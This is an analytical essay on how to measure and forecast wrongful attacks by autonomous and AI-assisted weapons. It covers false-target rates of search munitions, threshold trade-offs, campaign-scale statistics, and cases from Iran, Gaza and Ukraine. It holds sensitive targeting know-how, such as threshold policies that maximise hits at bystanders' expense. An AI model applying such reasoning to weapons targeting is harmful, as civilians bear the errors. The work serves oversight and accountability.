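A rate of 1.2 an hour and one in a thousand describe the same seeker over the same ground, though the first sounds more alarming. The hourly rate does not mean that a LOCAAS would have needed to search for an hour. It would have covered 50 square kilometres in twelve and a half minutes.

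Jacques assumes that non-targets are scattered at random. His formulas for mission success agreed with simulated flights to within 6 per cent in all eight cases, but the simulation also scattered the objects at random. Real vehicles gather in towns and along roads. If nine sorties in ten met nothing that could cause an error and the tenth crossed a town with ten times the average rate, the average would still be 0.25 false declarations per sortie. The share of sorties with at least one false declaration would fall from 22 to 9 per cent, but the chance for the sortie that crossed the town would be 92 per cent.

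### One sortie over 50 square kilometres

Suppose a single munition searches 50 square kilometres of a district that the enemy has left, and its rate is 0.005 false declarations per square kilometre. The expected number of false declarations is 0.25, so the chance of none is e^(−0.25), or 78 per cent. In the other 22 per cent of sorties the munition makes an attack, which is always wrongful because the district contains no enemy targets.

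If the district also contains real targets, at 0.1 per square kilometre, and the munition recognizes 80 per cent of those it meets, it will declare real targets at a rate of 0.08 per square kilometre and non-targets at 0.005, or 0.085 in total. The chance of at least one declaration in 50 square kilometres is 1 − e^(−0.085 × 50), or 98.6 per cent. The first declaration ends the flight, and it is wrong in 0.005/0.085 of cases, or 5.9 per cent. The chance of wrongful attack per sortie is the product of the two, 5.8 per cent. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, derive closed formulas for both kinds of attack that give the same figures.

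| | No real targets | 0.1 real targets per km² |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrongful attack | 22 per cent | 5.8 per cent |
| Chance of a correct attack | 0 | 93 per cent |
| Chance of no attack | 78 per cent | 1.4 per cent |
| Wrongful share of engagements | 100 per cent | 5.9 per cent |
| Average area searched | 44 km² | 12 km² |
| Wrongful attacks per hour of searching | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The buses in the two districts are equally easy to mistake for tanks, but they are safer in the district with tanks because the munition usually destroys itself attacking a tank within about three minutes, before it has passed many buses. The rate per hour of searching is the same in both districts, the rate per sortie differs by a factor of four, and the wrongful share differs by a factor of 17. The wrongful share agrees with the formula in the previous section at 50 non-targets per target.

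A force that tested the munition on a range full of target vehicles would record wrongful attacks in about 6 per cent of sorties. If it then sent the munition after an enemy who had withdrawn, the chance of a wrongful attack would be nearly four times higher, with no change in the software. If the intelligence is right and the 50 square kilometres contain exactly one target, Kish and colleagues' formulas give a 14 per cent chance of a wrongful attack and a wrongful share of 16 per cent.

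Flight tests of complete munitions would reveal little of this. The annex asked for three successful guided flights against a target, one of them with a bus among the surrounding vehicles. A munition with a 22 per cent chance of making a wrongful attack on each flight would get through three flights without making one almost half the time.

False attacks also mattered to the Air Force because each one wasted a munition. Jacques calculated that a munition's chance of destroying a single target hidden somewhere in 50 square kilometres falls rapidly once the false target attack rate exceeds 0.01. By his formula, the munition reaches the target before attacking something else 88 per cent of the time at a rate of 0.005, but only 37 per cent at 0.05. He reports that earlier analyses had found the false target attack rate to be the most critical factor in the success of such munitions.

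### Weapons that can attack more than once

A munition that destroys itself can make at most one wrongful attack per sortie, however bad its software, while a reusable armed drone can make as many as it has missiles. Kish (2005), in *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, covers munitions, drones with several warheads and unarmed aircraft that pass target coordinates to others. He treats the unarmed aircraft as having an unlimited supply of warheads, since it can keep reporting targets until it is recalled.

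Over the district with tanks, a drone with plenty of missiles would search all 50 square kilometres and make an average of 4 correct attacks and 0.25 wrongful ones, compared with 0.93 and 0.058 for the munition. The drone makes more than four times as many wrongful attacks per sortie only because it does more in each flight. Both weapons have the same rate of wrongful attacks per engagement and per hour of searching. A force would need about 4.3 munitions to make an average of 4 correct attacks, and these would also make 0.25 wrongful ones.

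The comparison changes where there are no targets left. The munition's 0.22 wrongful attacks per sortie are then almost the same as the drone's 0.25, because a second error in one flight is unlikely at this rate. Over a town with a false target attack rate of 0.2 per square kilometre, the drone would make an average of ten false declarations in 50 square kilometres, and with unlimited missiles it would attack each time. A drone with four missiles would almost certainly fire all four at wrong objects, and a munition would almost certainly destroy itself attacking one.

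Kish's worked examples limit the chance of at least one false attack in a sortie, so a drone that attacks one bus and a drone that attacks ten count as equal failures. His general formulas also allow a limit on the chance of two or more false attacks, or any other number. For a weapon with several warheads, the expected number of false attacks is more informative, and it should be stated with the number of warheads.

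Kish also found that extra warheads add little when the limit on false attacks is strict. In one of his examples, with a single target among many non-targets, this held as long as planners kept the chance of a false attack below 20 per cent. With so many non-targets, the first attack is relatively likely to be false, and one false attack is enough to count against the limit.

### Why an hourly rate does not travel

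An hourly rate depends on the software, the search speed, the ground and the target. Jacques writes that the false target attack rate will be significantly lower in a search for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than in a search for a command van around a highway junction. Few things look like a Scud launcher, but thousands of vans look like a command van, so a crew that loaded a different target profile could multiply the error rate even over the same ground.

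The invented densities below show the effect of the ground alone, for a munition that has an *f* of 0.001 and searches 240 square kilometres an hour.

| Ground | Non-targets per km² | False declarations per hour | Chance of a wrongful attack in 50 km², no real targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.25 per cent |
| Farmland | 2 | 0.48 | 10 per cent |
| Town | 200 | 48 | practically certain |

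The hourly rate is 4,000 times as high in the town as in the desert, so a planner could not infer the town's rate from the desert figure alone. Jacques advises estimating *f* from tests of the seeker and varying *η* according to the objects and terrain expected in the search area. That is sensible, but it assumes that *f* is the same in both places, although a town contains different kinds of object in different surroundings. His fuller formula multiplies the density of each kind of non-target by its chance of being attacked and adds the products, which also lets a planner estimate attacks on civilian vehicles separately.

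The hourly rate also depends on speed, because the area a munition searches in an hour is its speed multiplied by the width of the strip its sensor covers. The Israeli security research institute INSS (2025) gives cruising speeds of 150 to 600 kilometres an hour for loitering munitions. At those speeds, a munition covering a strip 800 metres wide would search 120 to 480 square kilometres an hour. With 0.005 false declarations per square kilometre, it would make 0.6 to 2.4 false declarations an hour. The true spread would probably be wider, because a faster munition has less time to look at each object. In Kish's model, doubling the search speed roughly doubles the error rate per non-target for a given hit rate, and so roughly quadruples the number of false declarations an hour.

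The calculation also assumes that the munition is always searching new ground, but loitering munitions often circle the same district. Four hours at 240 square kilometres an hour amounts to 960 square kilometres of coverage, or about nineteen passes over a district of 50. If every pass were equivalent to searching new ground, the munition would be expected to make 4.8 false declarations, and with no real targets present a wrongful attack would be almost certain. If the software gave every parked vehicle the same answer on every pass, the chance of a wrongful attack would stay at 22 per cent. Traffic raises the chance towards the higher figure because it brings new vehicles into the district. Over a busy road it makes more sense to count the vehicles that pass in an hour than the square kilometres searched.

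For these reasons the hourly rate of a loitering munition can be far below that of a LOCAAS with equally good software. The munition in the opening example met fifty objects in four hours, or about twelve non-targets an hour, while the LOCAAS meets 1,200. At an *f* of 0.001, the munition therefore makes about 0.0125 false declarations an hour, roughly a hundredth of the 1.2 calculated above for the LOCAAS.

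Dividing errors by flight hours instead of search hours can lower the rate further. If a munition flies for 80 minutes to reach its area and then searches for five, its error rate per flight hour is 17 times lower than its rate per search hour, although it cannot attack anything during the approach. Such flights are now common. Rozouvan (2026) reports, in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, that a defence source said Ukraine had used that many in three months. The Hornet has a range of more than 200 kilometres and an optical system for detecting, tracking and engaging targets autonomously. A total of 10,000 sorties is a poor measure of exposure without each munition's search time.

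### False alerts per second

Makers of recognition software also measure errors per unit of time. Unmanned Systems Technology's *The Advantages of Sense Aeronautics ATR 1.0 over Pretrained Models* describes a comparison that used detection probability (the hit rate) and false alerts per second, the number of false detections divided by the length of the recording.

Converting false alerts per second to an hourly rate can mislead. One false alert every 100 seconds is 36 an hour, thirty times the LOCAAS-like rate of 1.2. Whether that is worse depends on what the tester counts as an alert, since a truck misidentified in 600 successive images could be one false alert or 600. The rate also depends on how many vehicles the camera filmed, so it allows a fair comparison between two programs run on the same footage but is a poor guide to how either would perform elsewhere.

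An alert also does not necessarily lead to an attack. INSS distinguishes loitering munitions that home on radar emissions or satellite coordinates, some of which can be fully autonomous, from camera-guided ones, for which an operator selects the target and starts the attack. For a camera-guided munition, the alert rate measures the burden on the operator. It would become a rate of wrongful attacks only if the operator approved every alert or were removed. INSS expects better recognition software to make removing the operator possible.

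Reports from trials tend to be vaguer. Janes, the defence publisher, covered an assessment at Fort Benning in which US soldiers tested Bumblebee V2, an interceptor drone, against other drones. Interceptions had improved markedly, but target recognition was still not always accurate. Readers cannot tell from this description whether the drone overlooked targets or chased the wrong ones.

### What the attack threshold trades away

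Designers can lower any of these rates by requiring stronger evidence before the software declares a target. Kish and colleagues calculated how this affects a munition's chance of attacking one target among an average of 25 non-targets, using a standard type of curve to link the hit rate to the error rate. They looked for the setting that maximizes this chance, first with no limit on wrongful attacks and then with a limit of 20 per cent per sortie. The rest of the table applies their formulas to stricter limits.

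| Limit on the chance of a wrongful attack | Best hit rate | Chance of attacking the target | Wrongful share of engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the chance is then 32 per cent) | 72 per cent | 53 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 56 per cent | 48 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 34 per cent | 32 per cent | 24 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 18 per cent | 18 per cent | 22 per cent |

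Even with no limit on wrongful attacks, the setting that hits the target most often is fairly cautious. A munition that attacked everything it met would reach the target only about once in 25 sorties, because it would nearly always have destroyed itself on something else first. A commander who cares only about hitting the target therefore has reason to avoid wrongful attacks, up to a point. Beyond that point, restrictions also reduce correct attacks, though the first ones do so only slightly. Cutting the chance of a wrongful attack from 32 to 20 per cent prevents twelve wrongful attacks in every hundred sorties and loses about five correct ones. Going from 10 to 5 per cent prevents five wrongful attacks and loses fourteen correct ones.

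The last column of the table levels off because, on the curve that Kish and colleagues used, a stricter threshold eventually reduces correct and wrongful attacks in the same proportion. The wrongful share never falls below 20 per cent. A force could meet any limit on wrongful attacks per sortie by setting the threshold so high that the munition almost never attacked. If the force then flew more sorties to make up for the lost attacks, it would also bring back most of the wrongful ones. Only a better sensor or an area with fewer non-targets per target would bring the wrongful share below 20 per cent.

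Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, named this relationship the Weapon Operating Characteristic. It gives the best achievable chance of attacking the target for every permitted chance of attacking something else. He argues that the traditional measure of a weapon, its probability of killing the target with a single shot, is not enough for a munition that has to find the target first, because it leaves out the search and the possibility of attacking a false target.

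Such a curve can show a commander that a weapon cannot meet the requirements for an attack. Kish describes a hypothetical commander who wants at least a 50 per cent chance of attacking a target and less than a 30 per cent chance of attacking anything else, in an area where intelligence estimates up to four non-targets per square kilometre in places. Analysts calculate the curve for one, two, three and five warheads, and no setting meets both requirements. The commander has to accept more risk to bystanders, accept a smaller chance of success or find another weapon. Kish presents this choice as a matter of reading a graph, but the commander must also judge how many wrongful attacks are acceptable for each correct one.

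The threshold can change during a flight. Kish and colleagues found that, without a limit on wrongful attacks, the best policy is to start cautiously and relax steadily, until in the last moments the munition attacks anything it meets. The munition will be lost when the flight ends anyway, so holding back at that point does not improve its chance of hitting the target. An average hourly rate for such a munition would not show that the final minutes were by far the most dangerous. In the case in the table, the gain over the best constant threshold was at most 3.4 per cent, which seems too small to justify that danger. The stricter the limit on wrongful attacks, the closer the best policy comes to a constant threshold.

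Requiring a second munition to confirm each target also reduces both errors and hits. If each munition recognizes 80 per cent of real targets and they err independently, together they confirm 64 per cent, while *f* falls from 0.001 to one in a million. Munitions that follow the same path past the same objects will gain much less. Dunkel (2002), in *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Search Munitions*, found in simulations that confirmation reduced the number of targets killed when the false target attack rate was below about 0.005 per square kilometre and increased it above that. Jacques's figures show the same pattern. With highly lethal warheads, confirmation lowered the chance of mission success from 72 to 70 per cent at a rate of 0.005 and raised it from 20 to 49 per cent at 0.05. A force that judged the munitions only by targets killed would therefore drop confirmation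 when the false target attack rate was already low, and accept more wrongful attacks for a gain of about two percentage points in the chance of mission success.

Restricting the search can reduce wrongful attacks with a much smaller loss of successful ones than restricting the threshold. In another of Kish and colleagues' cases, intelligence gives an approximate position for the target, with a standard deviation of half a kilometre (taking their unit of distance as a kilometre). The munition spirals outward from that position to a radius of five kilometres, in an area with five non-targets per square kilometre. At the best constant setting, it attacks the target 61 per cent of the time and something else 39 per cent of the time. If the threshold alone is used to hold the chance of a wrongful attack to 20 per cent, the chance of attacking the target falls to 6 per cent. But nearly all the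 ground in that circle is far from where the target is likely to be. If the munition instead stops searching at a radius of one kilometre, with a hit rate of 70 per cent, the same formulas give a 54 per cent chance of attacking the target and a 19 per cent chance of a wrongful attack.

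## From a small error rate to a campaign total

To forecast the wrongful engagements in a campaign, an analyst multiplies an error rate by the number of events to which that rate applies. For the chance of attacking a non-target, that is the number of decisions about non-targets, and for the share of engagements that are wrongful, it is the number of engagements. In 2003, 18 per cent of the engagements by American Patriot batteries were wrongful. An analyst who multiplied that share by the 41,000 coalition flights would forecast more than 7,000 wrongful shoot-downs, although only two occurred.

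Counting decisions about real targets makes little difference to the forecast where targets are rare. But in an armoured battle where half the vehicles are enemy tanks, only 5,000 of 10,000 decisions are chances to attack a bus or a friendly vehicle, so a forecast based on all 10,000 would be twice as high as it should be.

### Ten thousand non-targets

A campaign with ten thousand decisions about non-targets is a small one. The munition in the opening example would reach that number in about 200 sorties, and LOCAAS-type munitions over ground with five non-targets per square kilometre would reach it in a little over eight hours of combined searching. The table assumes that errors are independent and that the error rate is constant. At least 95 in 100 such campaigns would have an error total within the range in the last column.

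| Chance of attacking a non-target | Expected wrongful engagements | Chance of at least one | Ordinary range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | practically certain | 80 to 120 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | practically certain | 4 to 17 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63 per cent | 0 to 3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5 per cent | 0 or 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1 per cent | 0 |

If each engagement has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrongful, a campaign of 10,000 engagements has a 37 per cent chance of no wrongful engagements, a 37 per cent chance of exactly one, and a 26 per cent chance of two or more.

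The chance of at least one wrongful engagement is practically 100 per cent in the top two rows, although one weapon attacks ninety more non-targets than the other. For rates of 1 in 100,000 or lower, that chance almost equals the expected number of wrongful engagements, so either figure will do.

The ordinary range comes from the Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected number. With 10 expected, the standard deviation is about 3.2, so two standard deviations on either side give a range of roughly 4 to 16 (the exact calculation gives 4 to 17). Two brigades using identical weapons on identical ground could therefore record 5 and 15 wrongful engagements by chance alone, and an inspector might well wrongly attribute the difference to the second brigade's training.

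Luck can also hide an improvement. Suppose an update halves the error rate, so that the expected number of wrongful engagements falls from 10 in one campaign to 5 in the next. In about one case in eight, the second campaign will still produce at least as many as the first. Chance variation matters less in larger campaigns. When 100 wrongful engagements are expected, the total will usually fall within about 20 per cent of that number. Totals can vary far more than this if errors share a cause.

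### Working back to the rate

A commander may start from the result instead and ask how good a weapon would have to be for a campaign to pass without a wrongful engagement. If *P* is the desired chance of none and *N* is the number of decisions about non-targets, then e^(−*Nf*) must equal *P*, so

*f* = −ln(*P*) / *N*.

For a 95 per cent chance of no failures in 10,000 decisions, *f* must be about −ln(0.95)/10,000, which is 0.0513/10,000, or 1 in 195,000. The example weapon of the earlier sections has an *f* of 1 in 1,000, so its failure rate would have to be 195 times lower.

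| Decisions about non-targets | For a 50 per cent chance of none | For 95 per cent | For 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 19,500 | 1 in 99,500 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 195,000 | 1 in 995,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 144,000 | 1 in 1.95 million | 1 in 9.95 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1.44 million | 1 in 19.5 million | 1 in 99.5 million |

A campaign ten times as large needs an error rate ten times lower to have the same chance of no errors. For a campaign of fixed size, raising that chance from 50 to 95 per cent requires a rate about 13 times lower, and no rate above zero can raise it to 100 per cent.

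By the same formula, a wrongful engagement becomes more likely than not after 0.693/*f* decisions, or about 6,900 decisions for a weapon with an *f* of 1 in 10,000. LOCAAS-type munitions meeting 1,200 non-targets an hour would reach that number in less than six hours.

### When the rate itself is uncertain

The calculations so far have treated *f* as known. In practice testers estimate it from a limited number of trials, and a good weapon may make no errors in any of them even if *f* is above zero. The chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *f* gives almost exactly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 600 square kilometres that a LOCAAS-type seeker would have to search without a false declaration came from the same calculation.

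After 3,000 trials without an error, the upper bound on *f* is about 1 in 1,000 at the 95 per cent confidence level. A weapon that attacked one non-target in 1,000 would still pass such a test about one time in twenty, and over a campaign of 10,000 decisions it would make about 10 wrongful engagements. The clean record is also compatible with a rate of one in a million, which would probably produce no wrongful engagements in the same campaign. A commander therefore can't tell from the test which of these weapons the force has bought.

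A commander might prefer a single probability to a bound, but to calculate one, an analyst has to assume how likely each error rate was before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely, the chance that 10,000 further decisions will pass without an error is 3,001/13,001, or 23 per cent. That assumption is pessimistic, since it treats a weapon that attacks half of all buses as being as plausible as one that attacks almost none. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on extreme rates, including very low ones, and gives 48 per cent. Even with this prior, an error-free campaign is slightly less likely than not, because the campaign is more than three times as long as the test.

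Uncertainty about the rate also widens the spread of totals. Suppose testers think that *f* is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 19 in 10,000. The average rate is 10 in 10,000, so the expected total over 10,000 decisions is still 10, but the campaign will produce either about one wrongful engagement or about nineteen. The chance of more than 17 rises from about 1 per cent to 31 per cent, and only about one campaign in five now falls in the range of 4 to 17. A forecast that gives only the expected number leaves out this wider spread.

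To show with 95 per cent confidence that *f* is below 1 in 195,000, testers would need about 584,000 independent trials without an error. At 1,000 trials a day, each on a different non-target, this would take about nineteen months. If the weapon made one error, they would need about 925,000 trials in total.

### The American strikes on Iran

Recent air campaigns show how many engagements a force can carry out. On 28 February 2026 the United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran. Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) gives more than 1,000 targets for the first day, based on statements by military units. By 5 March the total had passed 2,000, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said the effort was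 nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003.

The pace did not last. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), issued on 6 April, lists more than 13,000 targets over 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. A planner who multiplied the first day by 38 would have overestimated the exposure by a factor of nearly three. The pace also fell in Lebanon in September 2024. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm from air campaigns, reports that Israel claimed 1,600 Hezbollah targets in the first 24 hours before the number dropped to 280.

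These were not autonomous engagements. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons. Cooper insisted that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, as DefenseScoop reported, but also said AI could reduce work that once took hours or days to seconds. Faster work lets a force attack more targets, so AI can raise the exposure even where people approve each attack.

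A "target struck" is at most an engagement. The count of 13,000 leaves out every object that analysts considered and rejected, so an analyst can multiply it by a wrongful share but not by *f*. A wrongful share of 1 per cent would mean 130 wrongful engagements over the 38 days, and a share of 0.1 per cent would mean 13. These shares are illustrations, not estimates. The share would have to be about 1 in 19,000 for an even chance of no wrongful engagements.

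The number of targets is not a reliable guide to the number of sorties either. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) lists more than 11,000 targets and more than 11,000 combat flights, but these totals do not establish that each flight struck one target. The same sheet lists ground-based rocket launchers, which can strike targets without any flight, and one aircraft can carry bombs for several targets.

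A total of wrongful engagements also does not measure deaths. On the first day of the campaign, bombs killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils, at the primary school in Minab that Vals later used in its tests. The Arms Control Association cites a New York Times report that an American investigation had found the United States responsible. If the attackers mistook the school for part of the neighbouring compound, a campaign total would count the attack as one wrongful engagement, the same as an attack on an empty tractor.

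### Lavender

The best-known error rate for AI in targeting is the 10 per cent attributed to Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The figure is disputed. According to The Conversation, +972 Magazine, a non-profit outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, published the account in April 2024 after interviewing six unnamed Israeli intelligence sources. The Guardian's parallel report relied on the same six people, so it is not independent confirmation.

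According to the sources, the Lavender system marked 37,000 people as potential targets. IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* reports that internal checks found at least 10 per cent of the targets had no apparent link to Hamas. The reviewing officers mainly checked that the target was male and did not have to examine the raw intelligence. The sources said some reviews took as little as 20 seconds and amounted to a rubber stamp. The army rejects this account of the human role, saying that the system's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Nover notes in *Israel’s lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender exists.

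If both figures are right, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The 10 per cent is a share of the people marked, not of Gaza's population, so it corresponds to the "Attacked" column of the confusion matrix. If the system rated all of the roughly two million people in Gaza, 3,700 wrong marks would imply an *f* of about 1 in 530, meaning that it correctly left about 99.8 per cent of non-targets unmarked. If it rated only half a million people, *f* would be about 1 in 126. In both cases, 10 per cent of the people marked would have been marked wrongly.

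The 3,700 is not a count of wrongful engagements. Nover writes that the military used Lavender to order strikes on "thousands" of targets, which could mean far fewer than 37,000. If human reviewers caught none of the errors, about 100 of every 1,000 marked people the army attacked would have been the wrong people. A check that the target was male would have caught only the errors in which the target was a woman. The more thorough review that the army's account implies would have caught more, but the army has published no figures showing how many.

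The 10 per cent figure may understate the error rate because it covers only people with no apparent link to Hamas. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry has a link but is not necessarily a proper target. The National's *Data-driven deaths* reports that Israel's AI systems routinely run at a confidence level as low as 80 per cent. An average error of 10 per cent is consistent with that threshold, because the people just above it are the least certain cases and others score higher.

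The attacks on people whom Lavender marked were only part of the campaign. Airwars cites the Israeli military's announcement that it struck 11,000 targets in the first 23 days, about 478 a day. Not all of those targets were people, and the announcement did not break them down by the system that suggested them, so an analyst cannot apply Lavender's 10 per cent error rate to them.

### Growing exposure in Ukraine

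A weapon's error rate can fall while the number of wrongful engagements rises. Suppose each new generation of a drone makes a fifth as many errors per non-target as the last, but is so cheap that the force's drones meet ten times as many non-targets. If the first generation met 10,000 non-targets at an *f* of 1 in 1,000, the expected number of wrongful engagements would be 10. The second generation would produce 20 and the third 40, even though the third's error rate would be 1 in 25,000. The total falls only when the error rate shrinks by a larger factor than the exposure grows.

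The number of strikes in a campaign can grow quickly. Ukraine's forces recorded 819,737 drone strikes in 2025, each documented on video (Petriv, 2026, *Ukraine’s Drone Army Hit 820,000 Russian Targets in 2025, Defense Minister Says*), and more than two million in the first ten and a half months of 2026. The defence ministry's monthly totals, published in UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck more* (2026), rose from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October. To keep the monthly number of wrongful strikes constant over that period, the forces would have had to cut the wrongful share of strikes by almost 60 per cent.

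Better guidance is also cheap. In the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of a company that makes AI vision modules for small drones, puts the price of a module at roughly $70. Fitting a million drones would therefore cost about $70 million, less than 1 per cent of the $7.5 billion in drone contracts that the ministry awarded in the first half of 2026 (Kyiv Independent, 2026). The pilot still selects the target on the screen, and the software then steers the drone towards it even if jamming cuts the connection.

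Azhnyuk, who sells the products, said that in one brigade's preliminary results they had raised the proportion of drones that hit their targets from 20 to 80 per cent. If that holds, the drones would also hit four times as many of the objects that pilots select by mistake, because better steering does not improve the pilot's judgement. Azhnyuk hopes that full autonomy will multiply Ukraine's drone forces "by a factor of 100". If exposure grew by as much, the error rate would have to fall to a hundredth of its present level to keep the total number of errors the same.

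Ukraine's official strike totals are hard to use as a denominator for an error rate. *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes them as verified strikes against enemy targets, each of which earns the unit points it can exchange for equipment. A strike on a farmer's van should fail verification and be left out of the total, so the share of wrongful strikes can't be calculated from these figures. The targets also include unmanned vehicles and other drones. Ukrainian forces hit 408,000 Russian drones between January and late October (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones*, 2026). Interceptors that attack drones in the air may hit a friendly drone by mistake but are much less likely to hit a civilian vehicle such as a bus.

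The number of events over which failures are counted also depends on the unit. Чиренко (2026) reported in *Українські дронарі уразили 226 тисяч цілей окупантів за місяць* that drone units carried out 449,000 combat missions and hit 226,000 targets in July, so the same number of failures would give a rate per mission about half the rate per strike. In September, troops logged 1.8 million mission results in the military's software, seven times the number of verified strikes. Many of the logged results were presumably from flights without an attack.

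### How many drones choose their own targets

A person appears to have chosen the target in almost all of these strikes, though nobody has published the share. The closest figure, now old, comes from research by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reported by Breaking Defense (2025). Of nearly two million drones that Ukraine contracted in 2024, only about 10,000, or half of 1 per cent, definitely used AI guidance. Even this overstates the share of autonomous weapons, because a pilot has usually chosen the target before AI guides the drone over the last few hundred metres. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own.

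The share has probably risen since. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (June 2026) reported that AI-guided drones in Ukraine were increasingly able to choose targets when jamming cut off their operators. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (September 2026), an expert described an operator guiding a drone to an area, where the drone searches for and identifies the target. He still thought it was too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons, because a drone that strayed on a long flight could threaten civilians or friendly forces.

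Small shares of such large totals still produce many engagements. The table applies invented shares to a month with 257,000 strikes.

| Strikes in which the drone chose the target | Autonomous engagements in the month | Wrongful, if 1 per cent are | Wrongful, if 10 per cent are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 257 | 2.6 | 26 |
| 1 per cent | 2,570 | 26 | 257 |
| 10 per cent | 25,700 | 257 | 2,570 |

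The share of engagements that were wrongful would depend heavily on where the drones flew. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software could distinguish a tank from a person but could not reliably distinguish a soldier from a civilian. That failure could cause thousands of wrongful engagements in a town, but might cause few in a strip of front line that civilians have left, apart from attacks on the force's own soldiers.

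Russia's numbers are even less certain. It launched at least 57,549 long-range drones between January and October, according to *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026* (2026), a summary of work by the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua. Some of its jet-powered drones can recognize and track objects, but a Ukrainian air force colonel told reporters that it was hard to assess how much Russia was using AI, according to Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has probably used at least one fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties.

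### The attacks reported in June and July 2026

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, about an attack in Ukraine in which ten quadcopters killed Russian soldiers without any human control. The attack had taken place about two years earlier (Oxford Internet Institute, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (2026) cites the interview among recent developments without mentioning the earlier date, so readers could think the attack happened in 2026.

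HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* gives the fullest description of the test. The drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched to a mode in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. They had no connection to an operator and sent back no video. Human-piloted drones went to look afterwards, and the unit inferred from what they found that the quadcopters had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Kokhanovskyy had not supervised the test, and said that it was never repeated on a larger scale.

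The test gives very little information about an error rate. Kokhanovskyy said that anything the drones saw in the area would die, so protecting non-targets depended on choosing an area without any, not on the software. Even with confirmation that none of the ten drones attacked a non-target, the upper bound on the chance of a wrongful attack per sortie would have been 26 per cent.

In the other attack, on 6 July, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Later accounts rely on a New York Times investigation, which drew on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, operators sent the drone towards a petrol station, and software trained to recognize objects such as propane tanks chose the final aim point. On the way, the drone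 failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Bondar called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the deaths as happening without a human in the loop, which is true only of the last stage of the flight, because people had chosen the petrol station. The attack is also hard to classify. The software may have correctly recognized a propane tank, and the drone killed people because it flew into a building. If so, a tester counting recognition errors would record none. A tester counting wrongful engagements would first have to decide whether the petrol station was a proper target, and if it was not, the error began with the people who chose it. The three deaths would count as the result of a malfunction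 on a narrow reading and of a wrongful engagement on a broader one.

The denominator is also missing. The Molniya flew in a group of about half a dozen, but there is no public count of how many such drones Russia has launched or what they passed over. In December, UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) reported the view of Rob Lee, an analyst at the US-based Foreign Policy Research Institute, that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors. He expects Russia to produce more long-range drones and cheap cruise missiles in 2027 and to try to fit them with AI.

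## Errors that share a cause

Weapons that run the same software rarely make errors independently, although the campaign totals so far have mostly assumed that one munition's mistake makes no other more likely. If a munition mistakes a new model of bus for a tank because its training images contained no such bus, every munition with that software will tend to make the same mistake. This is a shared-cause failure, in which one flaw or condition produces errors in many weapons together. The average number of wrongful engagements may be no higher than with independent errors, but they will be concentrated in a few very bad campaigns.

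### How one flaw reaches a whole fleet

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes eight US Air Force F-22 fighters whose onboard computer systems all shut down as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had not revealed how the software would respond to the date line. If each aircraft had independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a failure, the chance of all eight failing would have been one in a trillion trillion. They failed together because they ran the same code and met the same condition.

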